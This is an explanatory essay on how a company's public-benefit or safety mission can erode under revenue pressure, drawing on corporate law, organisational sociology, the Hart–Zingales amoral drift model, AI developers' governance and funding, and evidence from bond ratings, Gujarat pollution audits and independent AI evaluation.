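# How a safety or public-benefit mission erodes when a technology company chases revenue

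## What does it mean for a company to lose its mission?

Mission drift is a lasting shift of an organisation's decisions away from its stated purpose, whether or not the wording of that purpose changes. Until recently, scholars used the term mostly for social enterprises, which are businesses that set out to solve a social problem by selling something. People now use it for technology companies too. Many of these companies began with a promise to the public, such as connecting the world or building artificial intelligence safely, and critics accuse them of now working for whoever pays them.

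The paying side of an organisation is the group whose money it depends on. Sometimes this is its users, but often it is advertisers, traders, corporate customers, investors or donors. Most people use search engines for free, for example, because advertisers pay to reach them. A company can usually serve its mission and satisfy its payers with the same decisions when the mission is to serve the people who pay, but when they are different people, somebody inside the company eventually has to choose between them.

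### Who a company answers to

That choice depends partly on the company's legal form. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board oversees the managers with the aim of maximising value for the shareholders. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to take proper care over decisions and to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. Shareholders can vote directors out or sue them. Still, the duties leave more room than people tend to think. Under the business judgment rule, American courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Directors of an ordinary corporation who want to weigh the public's interests are therefore largely safe in doing so already, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. (Its title borrows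 a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that market pressure makes companies shed social commitments even when most shareholders would keep them.)

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes, and generally only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue them for neglecting those purposes. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, explains in a 2026 article on OpenAI that a nonprofit may earn money and even own a business, but its board members cannot take a share of the earnings.

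A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with an extra obligation in its charter. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how much weight each interest gets, and it is doubtful that anyone else can make them weigh the public benefit heavily.

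Equity pay complicates this by turning an engineer who joined for the mission into an investor too. Start-ups pay their staff partly in shares, or in rights to shares, which are worth little unless the company's value rises. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes, and the term best fits those the company cannot do without. A nonprofit has no shares to give, so when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to offer equity, it set up for-profit subsidiaries, and employees moved into one of them.

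### Abandoned, rerouted or never meant

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) describes a mission as a statement of why an organisation should exist and how it should act. It defines mission drift as a break that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. Under this definition, a company that changes course in secret has not drifted until somebody notices, while one that critics accuse unfairly has. A company's decisions are therefore better evidence of whether it kept its promise than its reputation is.

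A gap between a company's words and its conduct can arise in different ways. A microlender, which makes very small loans to people too poor for ordinary banks, can drift from its mission simply by making bigger loans. Bigger loans cost less to administer per dollar and tend to go to better-off borrowers, so the poor clients the lender was founded to serve gradually disappear from its books. Grimes and colleagues cite research that describes this pattern. If it goes on long enough, the lender has abandoned its mission, even if each loan was sensible.

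Fairphone, a Dutch company, kept its purpose even though it changed from a campaign into a business. It began by campaigning about the minerals in mobile phones, then started selling phones to prove that the campaign's demands were practical. According to a researcher whose work the Rotterdam School of Management reports, the people at Fairphone came to see it as a "campaigning enterprise".

Some missions were only ever publicity. Grimes (2019), writing for investors in *Barron's*, recalls that big banks caught up in the financial crisis had published mission statements about integrity and trusting relationships with customers, but took high risks anyway. If those statements never guided the banks' decisions, the banks had no mission to lose.

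If an organisation never gave up money for its mission, the mission was more likely publicity than a commitment it later lost. The people named in the mission should still get what it promised them if the organisation has only changed how it pursues it.

Microfinance shows why neither question is easy in practice. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the field, accused several microlenders of drifting towards profit. Many had converted from charities into for-profit companies. Their defenders replied that only capital from public markets could make the industry big enough to reach the people who needed it. According to *Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020), a reply to Grimes and colleagues, the criticism receded in the face of that argument. That does not show that the defenders were right, because judging their claim would require knowing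 who got the loans.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also object that most organisations never had one clear purpose to drift from. Some pursue several goals in separate units, and others blend them. If a nanotechnology start-up puts more money into basic research, one observer sees it moving away from its commercial goal and another sees an investment in that goal. This is a good objection, and it means an accusation of drift has to name the goal that lost out. They add that earlier scholars used "drift" for a slow, unintended change that people often recognise only in retrospect, whereas a deliberate change is strategy. That difference matters a good deal when assigning blame, but rather little to somebody who relied on the old promise.

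### Earlier work on goal displacement

Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation replaces the goals it was set up to serve with other ones. The German-born sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing on his years in the German Social Democratic Party, which acted very cautiously although it talked of revolution.

In the extract *Oligarchy*, Michels begins with organisations that tried hard to control their leaders. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and written authority signed by every member to negotiate over wages. Any member could inspect the accounts at any time. Such arrangements work only on a small scale. As the parties and unions grew, the work required expertise, and salaried officials replaced the workers who had done it alongside their jobs. The Social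 Democrats opened a school in Berlin to train these officials. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 101 already had jobs in the movement or got one straight after the course, and the other forty returned to manual labour. Some people now depended on the movement for their living. According to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, he argued that the organisation's survival eventually took precedence over the revolution.

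Michels attributed this mainly to the pressures of running a large organisation, not to bad motives. The leaders he described sincerely accepted the norms they departed from. They did so without pressure from customers or investors, so revenue shouldn't be blamed for every case of drift. He overreached in calling the tendency an "iron law". Critics cited in *Michels, Robert* object that he used "oligarchy" for processes that may have little to do with each other, and that competition between parties gives ordinary voters some control over leaders. His method has held up better. In a 1907 article, he compared the party's radical statements with its actual policy to show readers how far apart they were.

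Later sociologists found the same thing elsewhere. Robert Merton described officials who first follow a rule as a means to an end and eventually follow it for its own sake. In a 1949 book, Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a Depression-era federal agency that built dams and promised to work through local people. According to an essay from Loyola University Chicago, the agency recruited support across the region so that it could move fast. Selznick found that established farming interests, whose backing the agency needed, gained a say over its policy, and the agency compromised some of its ideals. Those interests were not customers, but the agency's dependence on them makes them more like paying customers than anything in Michels.

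*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) describes social enterprises as hybrids of charity and business. This makes them hard to govern, because their leaders must answer for both social and financial results, and to several groups with a claim on the organisation. The paper distinguishes "differentiated" hybrids from "integrated" ones. A differentiated hybrid runs one stream of activity for profit and another for its social mission, while an integrated one pursues both goals through a single activity (Wolf and Mair, 2019, *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations*). A charity shop that funds a shelter is differentiated, so an outsider can watch the shelter's budget for signs of drift. A microlender is integrated and has no separate budget for its mission, so an outsider can detect drift only by looking at who the borrowers are.

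IESE Business School's *How to stay true to social goals under economic pressures* (2014) argues that economic goals are easier to stick to because they are easier to measure. A manager sees sales figures every month, but it may take years to find out whether a village is less poor, and people will argue about the answer.

### Four signs of drift

Outsiders can't observe an organisation's purpose directly, and the easiest evidence to check is whether its written mission has changed. Ebrahim noticed that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer included the word "safely", and he took this as a signal that profit now ranked above safety. Such edits can be innocent, because founders write missions before they know what the organisation will do, and later managers shorten or update them. OpenAI also continued to mention safety on its website. An unchanged statement is even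 weaker evidence that an organisation has kept its purpose, as the banks showed.

Spending and staffing are harder to fake than stated commitments. If a company moves money and staff away from the work that serves its mission, it probably cares less about that work than it did. But the work's share of resources can shrink while the total amount it receives grows, and sometimes the work has become cheaper. A company may also build up its commercial side for a few years to pay for the mission work.

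The most telling sign is probably that managers repeatedly choose revenue when it conflicts with the company's mission. One such decision means little, because a bankrupt company can't serve its mission either. Outsiders have trouble judging the pattern because they see a skewed sample. They hear about conflicts that leaked or ended in a lawsuit, but seldom about products that managers quietly dropped to avoid doing harm.

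Finally, the people whose job is to guard the purpose, such as a safety team, an ethics board or the directors of a parent charity, may lose their veto, their budget or their posts. But this may happen because they were bad at the job, or because the company moved their work to its ordinary product teams, where it may get done better. Guardians also have their own positions to protect, as Michels would have pointed out, so their complaints are useful but not neutral evidence.

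### An invented company

Saltmarsh is an invented company. Its founders promise free flood warnings to every household on the coast and fund them by selling detailed forecasts to insurers. In the second year, they turn down a lucrative contract that would have given one insurer exclusive access to the forecasts. They give up this revenue for the mission, so it is more than publicity.

By the sixth year, the company promises "the world's most trusted flood intelligence" in its mission statement, which no longer mentions households. In the second year, 30 of the 40 employees worked on public warnings, and now 36 of 200 do. Insurers have asked for five changes that would make the free service worse, and the managers have agreed to four, including a six-hour delay before new forecasts go public. A panel of scientists that could once veto such changes now only gives advice, and its chair has resigned.

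All four signs are there. The chief executive answers that the new wording was for investors, the public team is bigger than ever, there would be no money for sensors without the insurers, and the panel used to take months over every decision.

All of this could be true. The most helpful figure would be how much warning a household gets, which none of the four signs includes. If the warning has risen from nine hours to fourteen because the insurers' money bought better sensors, Saltmarsh can fairly claim to be pursuing its mission by new means, although households would be getting twenty hours without the delay. If it has fallen from nine hours to five, the chief executive's answers are no longer a sufficient explanation, and the word "drift" is fair. Even then, the insurers may not be the only cause. Michels would have expected trouble just from the departments and careers that came with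 growing from 40 people to 200.

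## How does the pursuit of revenue change a company's decisions?

Saltmarsh's managers were free to refuse the insurers' requests but agreed to four of the five. Organisation scholars would explain this by resource dependence, the theory that whoever controls something an organisation needs gains influence over what it does.

### Power over an organisation's income

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) is the standard statement of resource dependence theory. Its idea of power comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that one party has power over another when it controls something the other values and cannot get elsewhere. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily buy car bodies in volume from anyone else, and Fisher sold most of its output to General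 Motors, so each had power over the other.

According to AcaWiki's entry on *The external control of organizations*, an organization depends more on a resource when the resource is more important to it, fewer parties control it, and those parties have more freedom to decide who gets it. Suppose one insurer pays Saltmarsh $6 million of its $10 million in yearly income and can cancel at a month's notice. The insurer hardly needs to threaten anyone, because Saltmarsh's managers can work out what a refusal might cost. If sixty insurers each paid $100,000 instead, Saltmarsh could lose any one of them and still keep 99% of its income.

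Pfeffer and Salancik describe several tactics for managing dependence, of which finding more customers constrains the organisation least. The organisation can also form an alliance with the party it depends on, merge with it, or offer it a seat on the board, which trades some control for support. The Tennessee Valley Authority did something similar with farming interests. Investors in start-ups usually insist on board seats, and the board hires and fires the senior managers (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

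Having many customers does not help much if they all want the same thing. Sixty small insurers who all want a six-hour delay are about as hard to resist as one large insurer. If half of them wanted faster public warnings, because warned households move their cars and claim less, the managers would have room to choose. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, found the theory well supported in several fields, but complained that researchers mostly neglect the competing agendas of the outsiders an organisation depends on.

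Some of the best evidence comes from a large state university in the American Midwest, an organisation with no shareholders. In their paper on the bases and use of power in university decisions, Salancik and Pfeffer found that a department's power was more closely related to the outside grants and contracts it won than to anything else, including its national prestige. In related work on university budgets, they measured power by interviewing department heads and counting seats on the main committees. The more powerful a department was, the less its budget and teaching staff depended on its workload and on student demand for its courses. Teaching is a large part of a state university's purpose, so this looks a lot like drift from its mission. But power may also help a department win grants, since one with friends on the committees can probably hire people who win them.

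The 1978 book's evidence on mergers and shared directors is weaker. Davis and Cobb point out that it compared industries rather than individual companies. It reported that competitors in concentrated industries shared directors more often, although American law has forbidden competitors to do so since 1914. This is probably because the industry categories were very broad. The chemicals category, for example, included both DuPont and Revlon.

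### From a customer's wishes to an engineer's day

Resource dependence explains why managers listen to those who pay, but people who never meet a customer make most of the decisions in a technology company. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, traced how customers' demands reached such people in the disk drive industry. They found that leading firms put money and enthusiasm into projects for powerful customers and gave little of either to simpler drives that only new markets could use at first. Newcomers built those drives and later took over the main market.

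Christensen and Bower were explaining commercial failure, and the neglected projects in their study would eventually have made money. A project for people who will never pay is even harder to justify in a budget meeting, so it never gets engineers, even if nobody opposes it.

Product metrics can also put this pressure on daily work. A software team typically tests a change on some users and keeps it if a chosen metric improves. Suppose Saltmarsh judges its team by how many insurers renew their contracts, and lets the team make any change that helps renewals unless it delays household warnings by more than five minutes. If the team makes thirty such changes in a year that delay warnings by two minutes each on average, the warnings will arrive an hour later by the end of the year, even though no manager decided to delay them by that much.

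The five-minute limit was meant to protect households, but it applied to each change separately and nobody kept a running total. A team that had to maximise hours of warning could use the same method to improve the free service, so the problem is which number the team is told to maximise. Companies tend to choose one linked to revenue, partly because, as IESE Business School noted, economic results are easier to measure.

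### Fewer people left to object

Hiring can change the prevailing view within a company even if no employee changes their mind. Suppose 30 of Saltmarsh's first 40 employees would object to delaying a warning, but only 40 of the next 160 would, because the company now mostly hires people who know the insurance business. The share of staff who would object falls from 75 per cent to 35 per cent. If 15 of the original objectors then resign over the delay, the share drops to about 30 per cent, and those 15 were probably the people most willing to speak up.

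*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that employees and investors will sort themselves among AI developers by how seriously they take warnings about AI. Employees who doubt the warnings may prefer a company that pays more and attaches fewer conditions, and investors who doubt them may fund it. Employees who leave a company over safety can still influence the industry from elsewhere. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic, which professed a commitment to safety from the start.

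A company's own surveys can also become misleading when unhappy users leave. If 600 of 1,000 households are happy with Saltmarsh's app and 300 of the 400 unhappy ones delete it, the share of happy users will rise from 60 to 86 per cent in the next survey, although no more households are happy than before. Managers who read only the survey will think the delay was a success.

### Why shareholders with a conscience still sell

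Shareholders could object too, and many presumably would. People pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken, so they probably care about more than money when they buy shares. Hart and Zingales (2017) start from this point in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, a response to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that companies should make money and let their owners spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree with him about charity, because a shareholder can donate a dividend as easily as the company can. They disagree when profit and harm come from the same activity. If a shop sells high-capacity gun magazines, its shareholders cannot easily undo the damage by giving their dividends to a gun-control campaign.

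Their model shows how a company can do harm that most of its owners would vote against. Suppose 10,000 people each own one share in a company worth $100 million, or $10,000 a share. A harmful strategy would add $10 million of profit, or $1,000 a share, and do $30 million of damage to people who own no shares.

Hart and Zingales assume that a shareholder takes damage into account only when she feels responsible for it, and only in proportion to her stake. If she owns one share in 10,000, she feels responsible for $3,000 of the damage. She gives that amount a weight between zero and one, where one means that harm to others counts as much as her own losses. With a weight of one half, the damage feels to her like losing $1,500.

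When shareholders vote directly on a profitable but harmful strategy, each votes as if hers will be the deciding vote, because that is the only case in which it matters. Suppose the strategy would bring $1,000 in extra profit and cause $3,000 in damage. A shareholder who gives the damage half as much weight as the profit counts it as a $1,500 loss and votes against the strategy. If she gave it one tenth as much weight, she would count it as a $300 loss and vote in favor. The dividing line is a weight of one third, the extra profit divided by the damage, and the company rejects the strategy if more than half of its shareholders are above that line.

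Suppose all 10,000 shareholders have a weight of one half, so they would reject the strategy unanimously. A bidder who cares only about money offers $10,600 a share to anyone who wants to sell, and says that if he gets more than half of the shares, he will force out the remaining owners at $10,300. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed gets $300 more by selling now. If she expects it to fail, she can sell at $10,600 and buy back at $10,000, for a $600 gain.

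Suppose the harmful strategy would feel like a $1,500 loss to a shareholder, but there is only one chance in 10,000 that her sale decides the outcome. The harm then counts for just 15 cents in her decision, so she sells, and so does everybody else for the same reason. The bidder pays $106 million for a company that will be worth $110 million under the harmful strategy. A board that expects this may adopt the strategy first, to keep the share price too high for a bidder.

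The process does not work in reverse. A benevolent bidder would have to pay $110 million for the harmful company, which would be worth only $100 million after he cleaned it up. Hart and Zingales assume that people get no lasting satisfaction from damage they prevent, so nothing would make up for his $10 million loss, and he does not buy the company. They call this one-way movement "amoral drift".

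### How far the model applies

Hart and Zingales's argument depends heavily on their assumption about responsibility. To support it, they cite experiments in which people avoided moral choices. In one, between 10 and 25 per cent of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser was coming. This suggests that people avoid responsibility when they can, but it is weak evidence that a shareholder feels responsible for exactly her share of the damage.

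Hart and Zingales later dropped that part in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022). There, a voter considers the whole effect on other people, which is the damage minus the profit her fellow shareholders would give up. In the example, that comes to about $20 million. If she gives this effect a weight of one tenth, she compares her own $1,000 of profit with about $2 million and votes against the strategy. Even a weight of one in 10,000 would be enough to change her vote. When a company's shares are spread among many small shareholders, almost anyone who cares at all about the effect on others votes for the cleaner option.

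That makes voting look very promising, but it also weakens the explanation of takeovers. Suppose a shareholder with a weight of one half faces the same bid and counts the whole effect. If she has a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive, she values the expected damage at roughly $1,000, which is more than she gains by selling. She sells only if she thinks her chance is much smaller than that, which it may well be if she expects nearly everyone else to sell.

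Other moral views also change the result. Hart and Zingales accept that a shareholder who asks what would happen if everyone acted as she did might refuse to sell, which would block the bid. A shareholder who feels as guilty about harm she allows as about harm she causes might buy a harmful company to clean it up. But with a weight of one half, she would already need to own more than two thirds of the example company for this to seem worthwhile.

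American law has largely blocked this kind of takeover. Delaware courts have made it very hard to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that in effect requires a bidder to win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders can again act on their ethical concerns when they vote. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that the unrestricted takeover market in their model no longer exists in the United States.

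Hart and Zingales think some drift towards profit remains because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise financial value. By their 2017 figures, institutions owned 60 per cent of publicly traded shares and households 27 per cent, so individuals with ethical concerns about a company often have no vote on its decisions. The business judgment rule protects directors who turn down profit, but according to Hart and Zingales, only as long as they claim the decision will pay off in the long run. The directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, were more open about their philanthropic aims, and a Delaware court ruled against them in 2010.

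Some evidence suggests that who owns a company affects its decisions. Shive and Forster, cited by Hart and Zingales, found that privately held companies curb pollution more than publicly traded ones. Shareholders sometimes vote as the model predicts. In 2021, 81 per cent of DuPont's shareholders supported a proposal to make the company disclose how much plastic it releases. But disclosure costs shareholders little, so the vote is weak evidence of whether they would give up a tenth of their shares' value.

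Companies often blame competition for their choices, but in the model it can make shareholders more willing to refuse a harmful strategy. If prices fall so far that a clean company would have to close and a harmful one would make only $2 million, shareholders give up $2 million by refusing the harmful strategy, instead of the earlier $10 million. A weight of one fifteenth is then enough to make them refuse. Hart and Zingales concede that managers and workers may care more about keeping the company alive. They also consider a market with a single rival that already uses the harmful method. If the company refuses to use it, the rival gets the customers and the damage may happen anyway. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that somebody else would otherwise do.

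### Employees and suppliers who own shares

Hart and Zingales had in mind a listed company with thousands of small owners. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with few owners when *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argued that both had protected themselves against the wrong people. Each had weakened shareholders' control over the board, but OpenAI had given large stakes to its employees and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power, and Google and Amazon had invested huge sums in Anthropic. These superstakeholders want profit as much as any shareholder, and they can cripple the company by leaving.

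Owning shares gives employees a reason to want the company to take more risk. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing if the company triples in value and loses her job if it fails, so she has reason to be cautious. If she also holds $1 million of shares, a gamble with even odds of tripling the company's value or wiping it out would make those shares worth $1.5 million on average. The risk of losing her job does little to deter her when every competitor is hiring. OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled, from $29 billion in 2023 to $80 billion in a February 2024 sale of employees' shares.

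A supplier can have power over a company without owning its shares. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, which is a clear example of resource dependence. Owning shares in OpenAI gave Microsoft a further reason to use that power in favour of growth. OpenAI had little choice but to issue equity, since start-ups rarely have the cash to pay for scarce talent and computing, and banks are reluctant to lend to them.

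The chapter's main evidence is the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. By Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The chapter admits that its account of their motives is speculative. In their letter, the employees accused the board of undermining the mission, and many of them may have meant it. They could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because they doubted the directors' competence. The episode is good evidence that the staff could overrule the board, but much weaker evidence that money motivated them.

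Both companies have since filed to go public, OpenAI in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*) and Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a voting structure that would make a hostile takeover difficult. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors, and the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The class of shares held mainly by strategic business partners carries no votes, and employees other than the co-founders will get a class that votes only on certain matters.

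This does little to answer the superstakeholder objection, because these groups don't depend on votes for their power. Engineers can still resign, and suppliers still control the computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which it can hardly pay without much more revenue. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the employees' votes, though few, may count in the most important decisions.

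### Pay tied to safety, and debt with a penalty

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses two ways of changing what superstakeholders want. The first is to tie their shares to safety. Companies already use performance share units, which pay out more or fewer shares after about three years, depending on results. An AI developer could award more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

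A pay penalty for poor safety has to be large to outweigh the gain from releasing a product early. Suppose an engineer expects 1,000 shares worth $100 each, and a poor safety score would cut that to 800. If an early release leads to the poor score but lifts the share price to $150, she gets $120,000 instead of $100,000. The cut would have to be more than a third to leave her worse off. A cut that large would also give everyone a strong reason not to report accidents.

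Tying pay to safety also requires someone to score the company's safety performance. The chapter warns against leaving this to a board that may drift from the mission, and prefers an outside evaluator modeled on Anthropic's trust. The delay before some harms appear is a harder problem. Biased outputs or copyright violations show up quickly enough to affect pay, but a researcher whose shares arrive in three years will not worry much about a danger decades away, and few people would accept a job that made them wait decades for their shares. Tying pay to safety is therefore most useful against harms that appear soon and that outsiders can count.

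The other proposal is to pay staff and suppliers in cash and to borrow on terms that make it expensive to abandon the mission. With a "corporate social responsibility bond", the company repays nothing as long as it meets its social goals. Suppose the company in the takeover example had issued $12 million of these bonds. The harmful strategy would earn $10 million but trigger a $12 million repayment, so even a bidder who cared only about profit would leave the company as it was.

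"Flexible low yield paper", or FLY paper, is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If a $5 million loan turned into a fifth of the company, the existing shareholders would no longer owe the $5 million, but they would lose shares worth about $23 million. This is a strong deterrent, but it also lets the lenders profit from a breach, which creates a conflict of interest if they have to decide whether one happened.

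Both instruments work in theory, but it is difficult to find enough buyers. Someone who buys a social responsibility bond gives the money away if everything goes well. The penalty also has to grow with the profit at stake, because a $12 million penalty will not stop a company from pursuing a strategy worth $1 billion. OpenAI has said that donations and investments with capped returns could not cover the cost of developing advanced AI, and lenders seem unlikely to accept even worse terms on that scale. Ordinary loans would be easier to get, but Hart and Zingales list heavy debt among the ways a founder can push managers towards profit.

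Any company that adopts these schemes alone also risks losing staff and investors to competitors without such conditions. Fan and Nguyen would instead change corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Nobody could then escape the requirement by moving to another start-up under the same law, but the committee would still face employees who can threaten to leave together.

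## Is there proof that judgments follow whoever pays?

Nobody can tell from the letter OpenAI's employees signed in 2023 whether money influenced them, and most case histories have the same weakness. A company that starts selling something usually also grows, hires and faces competitors, and any of these could change its decisions. A better test would compare judgments of the same thing, changing only who pays for them. Researchers have come fairly close to this in studies of bond ratings and pollution audits.

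### A switch in who paid for bond ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a rating agency grades how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it. Issuers with better grades pay less interest. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies graded the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

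*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the grades that Moody's and S&P gave the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose until the two agencies' grades no longer differed. A stronger economy would have lifted both agencies' grades, so it does not explain why the difference disappeared.

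In a 2011 summary of the paper, Jiang, Stanford and Xie estimated that ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This is the most convincing part of the study, because a general change in S&P's methods should have lifted other bonds too. Still, the evidence comes from one switch by one agency. The higher grades weren't necessarily wrong, either. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying, since investors probably complain more about a bond that fails than about a good one they missed.

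In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) checked ratings against defaults. Firms that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms. If they had deserved those ratings, they should have defaulted less often, but they did not. Investors seem to have noticed, because they wanted a discount on these firms' bonds. But firms that got poor ratings may have left their agencies, so long relationships could partly be a result of generous ratings rather than their cause.

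A rating agency's owners, as well as its customers, may influence its ratings. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5 per cent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference was larger when the investment was bigger or had been held longer.

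Charging investors again would not necessarily stop agencies from inflating ratings. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous grade lets them own a high-yield bond while holding less capital. Fazeli blames the regulations, which reward inflated grades whoever pays. The finding also fits the idea that a rater leans towards its customers, whatever they want.

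The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends letting credit rating agencies charge issuers. It argues that this model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that better-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often even in the 2008 crisis. That shows the agencies could still rank securities, but it doesn't rule out inflated ratings. If an agency rated every security one category too high, the better-rated ones would still default less often.

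### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of them.

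The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half, the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

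The repeat visits showed that auditors under the old system underreported pollution. They reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, where a reading would attract little attention, but the engineers found 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings.

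Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a plant under the new system, although those plants were no dirtier than the others. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear that the regulator would cut off their electricity. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimated fall also depends heavily on a few extreme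 readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts. Every plant in the treatment group got the random auditor, the central payment, the higher fee and the repeat visits together, so nobody can say how much would have changed if the only reform had been to stop factories paying their auditors directly. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. The pollution auditors reported at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped. But all the plants got it at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. Auditors were already reporting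 higher readings in the first year, so the other parts had some effect without the bonus.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A central pool does little good if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor chosen by lot can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. This is plausible, so the result does not show exactly that judgments follow whoever pays. The auditors' reports changed when the factories lost control over hiring and payment and somebody began to check the work. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

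### Evaluators who need an AI company's permission

Outside evaluators of AI models are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that AI developers choose and pay for their own evaluations, and largely control what evaluators test and what becomes public. The paper compares this to the years before the 2008 crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

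An evaluator who takes no money still depends on the developer for access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

No study yet seems to measure how much this dependence changes evaluators' findings. Such a study would need several evaluators to judge the same model on different terms, much as S&P and Moody's once graded the same bonds. For now, the evidence is mostly about the terms themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said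 that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were reasonably worried about trade secrets, but a person who knew about past dealings with them told Reuters that what the companies consider secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

Two days after that story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company promised that METR would publish its results and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can require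 redactions of certain sensitive findings.

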